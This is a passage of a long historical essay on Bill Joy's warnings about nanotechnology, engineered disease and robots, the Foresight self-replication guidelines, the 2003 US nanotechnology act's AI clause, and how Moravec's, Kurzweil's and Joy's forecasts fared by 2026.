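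The next day Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the danger of artificial intelligence, agreed with nearly all of this. He signed his message as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of Foresight, and Freitas had thanked him for comments on an earlier draft. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Yudkowsky (2000) thought the world would have to survive an arms race before it faced gray goo, because nanotechnology would first produce cheap jet fighters and nuclear weapons in large numbers. He also thought the paper made the battles against goo too tidy. People could not keep intruders out of their own computers, where they could inspect every byte, so he doubted that they would keep out intelligent opponents in the physical world.

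Yudkowsky also noticed a technical problem with Freitas's assumption that a single broken chemical bond would disable a machine. The assumption is cautious for showing that nanomachines can work, but incautious for setting a limit on how fast they can spread, because tougher machines would need less shielding from ultraviolet light and so could be smaller and copy themselves faster.

Despite these objections, large numbers of machines still can't multiply without giving off heat, and nobody is likely to build a world-eating machine by mistake. The dates depend on how efficient the machines are, and the paper gives little reason to think that defenders who detected an attack could stop it.

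Despite his reassurances, Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, exempting biology and computer simulations. He also wanted satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots and a long-term research programme on defences. He was proposing to relinquish the machine that Joy feared, but not the whole field of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky opposed even that. He asked why nanotechnologists should call attention to themselves and risk a ban on everything when Foresight could publish voluntary guidelines instead. He doubted Freitas's reassurances, but for the moment he was more worried about a public panic.

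### The Foresight guidelines

According to the Foresight Institute, Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and nine others drafted the guidelines at a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Merkle attached a draft to testimony he gave to Congress that June. The group was still debating whether the guidelines were ready for wide publication when Joy's essay appeared.

In May 2000, within two months of Joy's call for relinquishment, Foresight invited him to discuss the guidelines, which were the main alternative to it. He made several suggestions, including requiring developers to buy insurance. Insurers would presumably charge more for a dangerous design, which would give a company a financial reason to choose a safer one. The organisers included his feedback in the next version and put it on the web for comment.

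The guidelines define a self-replicating machine as one that contains both the equipment to build a copy of itself and the instructions for doing so. A machine that lacks either part does not count. Developers should avoid self-replicating machines except in approved and controlled circumstances, and any they do build should meet two conditions:

- The machine must depend on something that people have to supply on purpose, such as an unusual material, a source of energy or a stream of information. It then can't copy itself anywhere in nature.
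- The machine must be unable to evolve. Its instructions should be stored in a code that any copying error turns into gibberish.

The second condition matters because living things evolve. Most errors in copying DNA leave the organism alive, and occasionally one helps it survive. A nanomachine with the same tolerance for errors might eventually lose its need for the special material. With the scrambled code, an error should produce a machine that doesn't work at all.

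The broadcast architecture, which Merkle had published in 1994 and defended at Stanford, meets the first condition because the machine's instructions come from outside. In Kurzweil's description, they come from a secure server that would not send the code for unwanted copies. A machine that escaped into a forest would be surrounded by carbon but have no instructions for using it. Kurzweil noted that ordinary living things cannot have this safeguard because every cell carries its own DNA. He regarded it as one way nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology, and he hoped that engineers might eventually replace the DNA in cells with nanomachines that took their instructions from outside.

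In a later version of the guidelines, the Foresight Institute went further and said that molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying machines at all. It relied on a 2004 paper in which Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that such machines would be inefficient and needlessly complicated, and that it would be simpler to build a factory of tiny tools that each did one job. A tool taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. If they are right, industry would not create gray goo by accident while trying to make cheap goods, and it would not need the assemblers in *Engines of Creation* that had worried Joy.

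The guidelines offer less protection against deliberate misuse, which they compare to the problem of controlling people who write computer viruses. They reject a complete ban partly because a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it, but those people would ignore guidelines too. The document takes the form of scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each rule, written in the hope that inspections and legal penalties might follow later.

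Voluntary guidelines had one good precedent. The US government's rules for recombinant DNA research bound only publicly funded scientists, but privately funded laboratories submitted their work for review anyway. However, they did so because they chose to be cautious, and Freitas and Merkle's 2004 book still lists the danger of the end results as the first argument against trying to design an assembler.

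### Artificial intelligence in an American law

In April 2003 the science committee of the House of Representatives held a hearing on the risks of nanotechnology, as part of its work on a bill to fund research. The briefing paper in the committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) cites Joy's essay and reports that many experts had dismissed his predictions as science fiction, but that he had energised a debate. It adds that Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny robots hunt people, had brought Joy's concerns to a wider public in November 2002.

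Joy did not testify, but Kurzweil did, alongside Peterson of the Foresight Institute, the chemist Vicki Colvin and the political scientist Langdon Winner. Kurzweil told the House Science Committee that nobody was proposing to release self-copying machines into nature, and that the industry's guidelines existed to prevent it. Colvin was more concerned about particles already in cosmetics. They were small enough to enter the body's cells, and very little was known about their long-term effects. In his closing remarks, according to the committee's summary, Kurzweil supported her proposal to spend 5 percent of the budget on social, ethical and environmental research.

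Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, took more interest in intelligent machines than any other committee member. He told the witnesses he had hours of questions and invited them to lunch. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reported that warnings from scientists and from writers such as Crichton had motivated him. Sherman thought one of humanity's last important choices might be whether to be replaced by an engineered living species or by a computer. He worried more about the living species, because genetic engineers start with material that is already "self-aware and ambitious", while nobody knew whether a computer could be.

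On 1 May the committee accepted Sherman's amendment adding "nonhuman intelligence" to the concerns that the programme had to address. The House Science Committee's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) explains that this should include technologies that might create entities more intelligent than the average person. The committee also accepted his proposal for a study of safe nanotechnology that would cover self-copying machines and artificial intelligence, but it rejected his attempt to reserve 5 percent of the money for research on social and ethical questions. The House bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003), so 5 percent would have been about $118 million.

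President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, a compromise between the House and Senate bills, on 3 December 2003. The U.S. Code (2018) requires the Act's programme to make sure that people consider certain concerns as nanotechnology develops, including its possible use "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The clause doesn't restrict research or set aside money, and it covers artificial intelligence only as something nanotechnology might help to build.

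Joy and Kurzweil probably contributed to the clause, but only indirectly. Joy's essay was in the briefing paper, and Kurzweil appeared before the committee three weeks before it voted. Sherman put the subject into the House bill, and the final wording most likely grew out of his amendment. Neither The Hill nor Semiconductor Digest credits Joy or Kurzweil with the clause. Sherman remained interested in the subject for decades. His statement in *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2019) quotes Peterson on why the future will look like science fiction. In June 2026 he proposed that the government work with AI companies on controlling systems that might develop self-awareness, ambition or goals of their own (Sherman, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

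### The 1918 influenza genome

Joy and Kurzweil agreed in October 2005 that the genome of the 1918 influenza virus should not be public. The virus had caused one of the deadliest epidemics in history. Two teams of American scientists had reconstructed it, and the government had published the full genome in GenBank, an online database. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) reports that Kurzweil asked on 9 October for the genome to be removed. Eight days later he and Joy argued for this together in the *New York Times*.

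In an extract posted by Boing Boing (2005), Kurzweil and Joy called publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus "extremely foolish" and described the genome as essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They considered it more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, partly because nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. Making the virus from its genome would be difficult, they wrote, "but far from impossible". This is what Joy had called knowledge-enabled mass destruction in 2000, but the virus was a far better example than the novel he had relied on then, because it had already caused a deadly pandemic and anyone could now download its genome.

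Kurzweil and Joy did not want to suppress the research. Politech (2005) quotes them as saying that scientists could still publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, without the complete recipe. According to the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil & Joy protest risky (natural) nanomachine recipe publication*, they also asked for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit the publication of such recipes, and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses.

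The proposal avoids one of the main difficulties with relinquishment, that somebody has to recognise a dangerous discovery before making it, because the 1918 virus was already known to be dangerous. But it came too late for this genome. Anyone who wanted a copy could have taken one before the article appeared, and Joy had written that knowledge can't be taken back once it is out. Restricting such data can also hinder defence, because researchers who develop vaccines or watch for similar strains may need the same details as an attacker.

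Both men had changed their positions since 2000. Kurzweil, who had warned that bans would drive research underground, now wanted to restrict what scientists could publish. Joy now wanted a new Manhattan Project to build defences, although he had earlier treated the original as a warning about scientific momentum and had written that shields against engineered diseases would face the same difficulties as shields against nanomachines.

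## How the forecasts have fared, 2001–2026

By December 2026, most of the dates that Moravec, Kurzweil and Joy had given had passed or were only a few years away. Their forecasts of computing power are the easiest to score because all three gave figures.

### What $1,000 buys

Moravec expected that by about 2030 a $1,000 computer would perform 10¹⁴ operations a second, his estimate for the human brain. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was 2 × 10¹⁶. He thought hardware built for neural networks would reach it at a similar price by 2020, and an ordinary personal computer by 2025.

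The fairest thing to test these figures against is a graphics card, the part of a home computer that does the heavy arithmetic for AI. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080 went on sale in January 2025 for $999. Its speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic, meaning how many binary digits, or bits, it uses for each number. Many scientific calculations need at least 32 bits, but a neural network adds up so many numbers that small rounding errors rarely matter. Our World in Data (2025), in *GPU computational performance per dollar*, notes that modern AI training typically uses less than 32-bit precision because the calculations are faster. Nvidia's own specifications give these peak speeds:

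| Precision | Operations a second | Compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Compared with Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 5.6 × 10¹³ | About half | 355 times too slow |
| 16 bits | 1.1 to 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 to 2.3 times as fast | 89 to 178 times too slow |
| 4 bits | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 9 times as fast | 22 times too slow |

The range at 16 bits depends on whether the card keeps its running totals at 32 bits or 16. Nvidia also advertises 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 4 bits, but only for networks in which half the numbers are zeros that the card can skip.

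By October 2026 the card's price had risen to about $2,000, according to Stockton (2026) in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*. Graphics card prices in general rose 35 percent in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). At $2,000 a card, $1,000 buys half a card, which would put Moravec's target just out of reach or barely within reach at 16 bits. But American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so $2,000 in 2026 was worth about as much as $1,000 was when the two men wrote.

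At the precision AI uses, the hardware Moravec forecast arrived at least five years early. It may have arrived ten years early, because the RTX 3080 of 2020 already reached 1.2 × 10¹⁴ with the less exact totals and cost $699. The hardware Kurzweil forecast had not arrived by either of his dates at any precision. Moravec's cross-check, based on memory capacity, did much worse than his main estimate. The RTX 5080 has 16,000 megabytes, about one six-thousandth of what he thought the brain held.

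Kurzweil overestimated the pace. In 1997, $2,000 worth of neural-network chips could handle 2 billion connections a second, and he assumed that this number would double every year. In January 2025, $2,000 bought two RTX 5080s. The pair could handle about 900 trillion connections a second at 4-bit precision, counting each connection as two of Nvidia's operations (a multiplication and an addition). That is nearly 19 doublings in under 28 years, or one about every eighteen months.

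The doubling time for computing power per dollar has not kept shrinking, although Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns requires it to. In his 2010 review of his forecasts, Kurzweil still described "doubly exponential growth" in computing power per dollar, holding steady for 110 years. Between Nvidia's RTX 3080 and RTX 5080 graphics cards, released more than four years apart, 32-bit arithmetic per dollar at launch rose by only about 16 percent, whereas yearly doubling would have multiplied it by about twenty.

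The chips that companies buy for data centres have improved faster. The research group Epoch AI calculated that the performance a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a 90 percent range of 1.4 to 2.3 years, so even the fast end is slower than Kurzweil's pace. It measures performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. At the end of 2025 a dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² of these a second, so at 16 bits

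1.4 × 10¹² ÷ 16 × 1,000 dollars = 8.75 × 10¹³ operations a second for $1,000.

This is just under Moravec's figure. Reaching Kurzweil's would take nearly eight more doublings, or until about 2039 at the recent pace.

Both men did better on supercomputers. In 1998 Moravec expected the largest machines to match the brain, which he put at 10¹⁴ operations a second, within a decade. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed that speed in 2005. Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ and expected a supercomputer to match it in about 2010. IBM's Sequoia had that peak speed in 2012. Neither machine could think, and nobody knew how to make one think, a problem McCarthy and Holland had warned about.

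Joy's own hardware forecast looks good. He expected personal computers to reach 10¹⁵ operations a second by 2030. The RTX 5080 graphics card nearly reached that in 2025 using 4-bit numbers. For 16-bit numbers, speeds would have to double two or three more times, which would take until about 2029 or 2030 at 1.7 years per doubling. But Joy believed in this growth only after hearing that molecular electronics was practical, and manufacturers still make the chips from silicon. Kurzweil was also wrong about the material. He expected three-dimensional carbon nanotube circuits to be common by 2019.

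### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total, a figure that the programmer Dan Luu found other people often repeated. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil had earlier counted 108 predictions in the same book and called 89 of them entirely correct.

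Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sought an independent assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He first checked ten at random and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He then divided the predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them as "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false". One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, rated all 172. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he reported that 42 percent of the ratings were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers from the site Youtopia was harsher, with 30 percent of ratings true and 57 percent false.

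Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the predictions about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. About 24 percent of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and around 65 percent were "false" or "weakly false". "False" alone made up half of all ratings.

Much of the gap between 86 percent and 42 percent comes from how generously Kurzweil read his own words. He had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. Most people wouldn't call a phone in a pocket embedded in clothing. He defended his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye on the grounds that a few military units had them and he had not said they would be common. He had said that translating telephones would be commonly used. He admitted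 that none were on sale in June 2009, but noted that there were popular phone apps by December. He also counted some predictions that had not come true as essentially correct because they were only a few years away.

The volunteers had biases too. Readers who discussed Armstrong's results pointed out that a rater who hadn't heard of a new product would mark a true prediction false. The scores also depend on how a forecast is divided into statements. If three statements depend on a fourth, one mistake can count as four errors. Dividing a forecast can also raise its score. Kurzweil's "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel did not exist in 2009, but a volunteer gave him credit for the next statement, that local roads would still be conventional. Nobody compared him with another forecaster of 1999 on the same questions, so we can't tell from these scores whether he was better than his rivals.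 Armstrong thought even 30 percent was well above chance for such specific predictions, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

In the 2019 ratings, every rater chose "false" for the same five statements, all about virtual reality, including telephone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The raters thought Kurzweil did best on the persistence of an underclass and on privacy, where he had foreseen both near-unbreakable encryption and databases recording people's every move. His forecasts that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely were false in 2019 because people still preferred to meet in person, although the technology had been ready for years. The forecasts came true a few months later because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

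Several of Kurzweil's software predictions, including reliable speech recognition and translation apps for ordinary conversation, had come true only shortly before 2019. Others came true late, such as his prediction that people would be beginning relationships with "automated personalities" by 2019. Few people did so then, but many did with chatbots by the mid-2020s. Sceptics in 2000 had mostly accepted his hardware forecasts and doubted his software forecasts. On this record he was too optimistic about both, but his predictions about gadgets and medical devices fell furthest behind.

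### Moravec's robots

In 1999 Moravec expected small robot vacuum cleaners in homes by 2005, and at Stanford he described a self-emptying, map-making model he planned to have before 2010. The American company iRobot brought out the Roomba in 2002, ahead of his 2005 date, but it was a much simpler machine that had no map and wandered under a few rules until it had covered most of the floor. Roombas began to map rooms in 2015, and from 2018 they could empty themselves. Moravec's forecast was therefore too early for the machine he described, and he was wrong to think that customers would wait for it, since millions of people bought robots without maps.

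Moravec tried to build the industrial version himself. In 2004 he wrote that a company called Seegrid was making vehicles that navigated by sight, using onboard computers that performed about a billion operations a second. Seegrid later sold them to factories and warehouses. The mobile robot market grew even more than he had hoped, from about 10,000 robots worldwide in the late 1990s to a million in Amazon's warehouses alone by 2025. But many of Amazon's robots steer by coded stickers on the floor, much like the marker systems Moravec had wanted to replace.

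No universal robot went on sale in 2010, when Moravec had expected the first generation. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid household robot, for delivery from 2026. An employee could steer it by remote control through chores it could not do on its own. Neo roughly matches Moravec's first generation, but it is at least fifteen years late, and he had expected the second generation in 2020. Kurzweil expected reliable household robots to be ubiquitous by 2019, but apart from robot vacuum cleaners, they have not appeared.

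Moravec expected the first generation of robots to have 5,000 MIPS of computing power. Desktop computers passed that in the early 2000s, and the RTX 5080 graphics card is at least 20,000 times as fast as his figure, so a shortage of computing power can't explain most of the delay. Robot hands were a problem, and so was data, because engineers could not download millions of hours of experience at tasks such as folding laundry.

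Robots have been most successful at driving. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Kurzweil had expected self-driving cars to rely on intelligence built into the road, but Waymo put it in the car, so nobody had to rebuild the roads first.

### Machines that prove theorems

While robots were still learning to tidy kitchens, AI advanced faster than most professional forecasters had predicted. By December 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

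Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. If the September result holds up, this happened less than two years after the survey, and the median forecast was nearly thirty years too late. Todd, who writes about AI, had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

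The same thing happened with more routine measures:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32 percent (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
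| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records on political questions, were among those who most underestimated AI progress, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that forecasters did correctly predict that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Moravec had predicted that robots would make human labour worthless, but this had not begun on a scale large enough to show in total employment or output.

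Eighteen months is a short period, and forecasters who underestimated progress over it could still be right about the next ten years. But that progress does change how Kurzweil's dates look. He predicted that in 2029 machines would be creating significant new knowledge "with little or no human intervention", and in mathematics they did so three years early. He also predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and that people would largely believe them, which has not happened.

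Kurzweil still forecasts human-level artificial intelligence for 2029, and his publisher still advertises him with that date. The date made him an eccentric in 1999 but had become fairly ordinary by 2026. In the 1990s, many veteran researchers thought human-level intelligence would take centuries. In March 2025, Todd argued there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he underestimated the rate of progress.

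Human-level machine intelligence is hard to define. The machines of 2026 are better at research mathematics than almost anyone alive, but worse than most teenagers at emptying a dishwasher. Kurzweil's preferred standard is the Turing test. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the program for the human 73 percent of the time. In 2002 Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029. Their rules are much stricter. Each judge interviews each candidate for two hours, which leaves time to look for gaps behind the fluency a program can show in five minutes.

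Douglas Hofstadter, who had organized the Stanford symposium without committing himself to the forecasts, changed his mind in 2023. He told the game designer Amy Jo Kim in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought machines were hundreds of years from rivalling people, but now feared that they would soon surpass us. He was particularly troubled that programs such as GPT-4 do so well even though signals pass through their networks in one direction, because his own theory of the mind was based on loops.

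Hofstadter had criticized AI for decades and had nothing to gain from changing his mind, so his new view deserves some weight. But he was reacting to the same programs that everyone else could use, and he had no new argument about where they would lead.

### Whether their reasons were right

Moravec's main claim, that a lack of computing power was holding AI back, has fared very well. The neural networks of the 2020s descend from methods that researchers already had in the 1980s but that worked poorly on the machines of the time. McCarthy was partly right, since people also had to invent better designs, above all the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, in 2017. But they could test such designs only because they had fast chips, a dependence Moravec had pointed out to McCarthy in 1976.

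Moravec was wrong about where the computing power for AI would come from. He had given up hope of an AI project on the scale of the Apollo programme and was waiting for computers to become cheap. Instead, companies funded AI on that scale. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025 alone.

They needed that much because learning takes far more computation than thinking. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second would need

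2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 6,000 years.

The date when a $1,000 computer matched the brain, which Moravec and Kurzweil emphasized, had little to do with when machines became intelligent. Koza's figure at Stanford was for the computation needed to find a program, which is larger than the amount needed to run it. Kurzweil's reply that humanity would have to do this search only once has held up, since millions of people now use copies of the same trained model.

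Kurzweil expected the software for intelligent machines to come mainly from brain scans, but this approach has not worked so far, and the AI systems of 2026 were not built from such scans. In 1999 he told The Christian Science Monitor that by 2029 "we will have the ability to scan someone's brain" in every detail that matters to its processing, and that this would be routine by 2040. By 2024 neuroscientists had mapped the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Kurzweil was counting on copying 100 billion, about 700,000 times as many. A wiring map also leaves out the strength of most of the connections.

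They learned from text instead. Robert Wright, in a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), describes how a language model begins training without a dictionary or anything like one. As it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of writing, it develops its own system for representing what words mean. Wright quotes a 2018 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the method, who said it works much better to start with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever".

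Kurzweil partly foresaw this, but he expected neural networks to understand language before they read the world's literature, when in fact they came to understand it by reading. He also correctly predicted a worldwide information network, but he did not connect that forecast to the first, and the web supplied most of the text the networks read. Moravec expected a robot industry to gather the knowledge a mind needs, but ordinary people gathered it by writing online.

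That is also a large part of why machine reasoning came before physical skill. Moravec's four generations of robots put reasoning last, in 2040, although he is famous for an observation that points the other way. He had written in *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to make computers do well at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills at seeing and moving about. He thought this was because evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting those skills and very little time on abstract thought. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, gave him a good reason to expect reasoning first. But his schedule for robots followed evolution's order because he thought a mind would need a working model of the physical world to reason about, though mathematics, at least, did not seem to need one.

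Holland thought such forecasts needed a theory of intelligence. There is still no such theory, but engineers have built capable machines without one. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one at Go, the game Holland had used as his example. Its engineers trained a neural network on millions of examples to judge who was winning, and combined it with a search. Training let them do this without a simple rule or a theory, but it also left them unable to explain fully how the network made its judgements.

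Kevin Kelly's forecast of millions of specialised minds, as unlike people as a pocket calculator, has been less accurate so far. The most capable systems of 2026 are general. The same model can write software, translate a letter and prove a theorem, and a few companies make all the leading models. The millions of specialised minds may still come, but a calculator is no longer a good comparison for the machines people will live with.

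### Joy's three dangers

Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody had built one by 2020, and nobody has since. Chemists can make molecular machines, and biologists can redesign the ones in living cells, but none of these machines is a programmable device that can build almost anything, including itself. Joy expected profits from molecular electronics to pay for nanotechnology as a whole, but ordinary chips kept improving, so their makers earned the profits instead. Gray goo is therefore not measurably nearer, although AI that does original science could change this faster than human chemists would have.

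Joy's warning about engineered diseases was better founded. In 2002 American scientists built a working poliovirus from its published sequence and mail-order DNA, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported doing the same for horsepox, a much larger virus related to smallpox. Both teams were trained researchers, but neither needed rare materials or a large facility, which is what Joy meant by "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

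The attack Joy feared, with an engineered plague, has not happened. The worst biological attack on the United States since his essay came in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at Fort Detrick, a government laboratory, who acted alone and used a natural germ that doesn't spread from person to person. Twenty-six years without an engineered plague is some evidence that making one is harder than Joy implied, or that very few people want to. That evidence is weak, because such an attack would be rare anyway, and a single one might be enough to cause the harm he feared.

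Moravec had replied at Stanford that the world would mobilise a thousand times as many people against a disease as had created it. Covid-19, whatever its origin, tested that claim, and the world did mobilise. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators had approved vaccines by December. But millions of people still died, because the virus spread around the world in weeks.

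AI has added a way of spreading expertise that Joy did not consider. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This supports the view that laboratory skill is hard to learn from a screen. But the models were well over a year old by December 2026, and a novice is not the most likely attacker. Someone with a biology degree who lacks one or two pieces of knowledge may gain more from AI help.

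In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers known weapons, and the higher one covers new kinds. The 1918 influenza virus, whose genome Joy and Kurzweil wanted to keep from the public, would fall under the lower threshold, and Joy's "White Plague" would fall under the higher.

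Joy also focused his own efforts on disease. He became a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005, and early the next year the firm announced a $200 million fund for defences against pandemics and biological attacks. The fund is much closer to the Manhattan Project for defence that he and Kurzweil had just called for than to relinquishment.

Joy's third danger was a robot species that would displace people. No such species exists, and no machine is close to being able to build copies of its own body. The intelligence he expected robots to have is arriving as software instead. He also said that the dangerous technologies would need no large facilities, which is half right for AI. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading model, so governments know where to find them, unlike someone working with a virus in a basement. But a trained model is a file, and the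 several companies that publish theirs for anyone to download cannot take them back.

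## Was Joy's alarm independent of transhumanism?

When people arrive at the same worry independently, their agreement is evidence that the worry is justified, but it is much weaker evidence if one of them got the worry from the other. Drexler and Kurzweil had published warnings before Joy did, so for readers who knew their books, the value of his essay depended on whether he had reached his conclusions independently or was repeating theirs.

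Suppose a woman sees a car drive away from an accident and says it was blue. Witnesses like her are four times as likely to say "blue" when the car really was blue as when it was not. A juror who began with even odds should now put them at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If a man across the street, who is equally reliable and has never spoken to her, also says it was blue, the odds become

4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94 percent.

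If the man saw nothing and has only read her statement, the odds stay at 4 to 1. In general, his agreement multiplies the odds by

(the chance that he agrees if she is right) ÷ (the chance that he agrees if she is wrong).

Someone who would repeat her statement whether she was right or wrong has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. But suppose he reads her statement and then examines the paint the car left on a lamp post. If he would agree with her 90 percent of the time when she is right and 60 percent of the time when she is wrong, the ratio is 1.5 and the odds rise to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 percent. So he can add evidence even after reading her statement, as long as he might have contradicted it.

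Witnesses who have never met can also make the same mistake. If the street lighting makes grey cars look blue, two strangers will both get the colour wrong.

It is hard to tell from published work whether a writer reached an idea independently. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) looked for writings that seemed to have arisen independently, for example because they cited no earlier work on the subject. But missing citations are weak evidence of independence. Joy cited nobody for his point that an attacker could confine a nanoweapon to one area, although Kurzweil had already published it.

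Joy's alarm could have been independent of transhumanism in its factual premises, in its inference from them to danger, or in its judgement that the result would be bad. If he had worked out for himself when machines would match the brain, his agreement would support the forecast. If he took the forecast on trust but concluded for himself that it led to disaster, his agreement would support only the reasoning from the forecast to disaster. His dislike of a world run by robots, even if he came to it independently, is not evidence that such a world is coming.

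### The case that he borrowed it

The best evidence that Joy borrowed his alarm is his own account, which dates "the onset of my unease" to the day he met Kurzweil. Kurzweil agreed six months later that he had "played a role in bringing these dangers to Bill's attention". He had read Joy's essay by then and was claiming some credit, but he knew firsthand what they had discussed in the hotel bar. Joy's account is more convincing than Kurzweil's because it makes Joy look less original.

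The timing also counts against the idea that Joy's alarm was independent. By 1998 he had spent two decades struggling with unreliable software. He had read *The White Plague* almost twenty years earlier and *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s. None of this had alarmed him for long. Then he heard Kurzweil's forecast and became uneasy almost at once. He even encountered Kaczynski's argument through Kurzweil's book.

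Joy was also less of an outsider than his essay made him seem. The historian Patrick McCray lists Sun Microsystems, Joy's company, among the sponsors of the Foresight Institute's conferences. A company's sponsorship is weak evidence of what its chief scientist believes, but *California Dreamin'* (McCray, 2012) also found that some of Drexler's strongest support came from people who worked with computers. Christine Peterson of Foresight said they loved the idea of doing "with atoms what you can do with bits". Programmers are used to machines that follow exact instructions and copy files perfectly, so assemblers may have seemed more natural to them than to chemists, who know how atoms behave.

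Many scientists were scornful. *Will Small be Beautiful* (McCray, 2005) quotes one critic as saying of Drexler's following, "You might as well call it nanoreligion." But Joy belonged to a profession that was unusually ready to believe Drexler, so his belief added little independent support. Physicists were better placed to judge, and the ones Joy consulted after 1989 had told him that nanotechnology might not work.

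Joy credited the physicist Richard Feynman with first imagining nanotechnology, in a 1959 speech. Drexler had drawn on the same speech, so citing it gave Joy less independent support than Feynman's eminence might suggest. By McCray's account, the speech had faded into obscurity until interest in nanotechnology revived it two decades later, and Feynman never did research in the field. Feynman's argument that the laws of physics allow engineering on a very small scale was good, but it did not show that anyone could build an assembler within twenty years.

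### What he could check for himself

Kurzweil could have prompted Joy's alarm without supplying all the evidence for it. A homeowner whose neighbour warns him of a fire has his own reason to believe it once he sees smoke. How independent Joy's alarm was depends on how much evidence he saw for himself.

Joy had some independent evidence for Kurzweil's forecast of computing power. As a chip designer who had expected progress to slow by about 2010, he might well have rejected the forecast. He accepted it only after talking to Hasslacher and Reed, who knew about molecular electronics from physics rather than from Kurzweil. This was a real check, but a narrow one. His conclusion turned out to be roughly right, but molecular electronics was not the reason, since chip makers never adopted molecular circuits.

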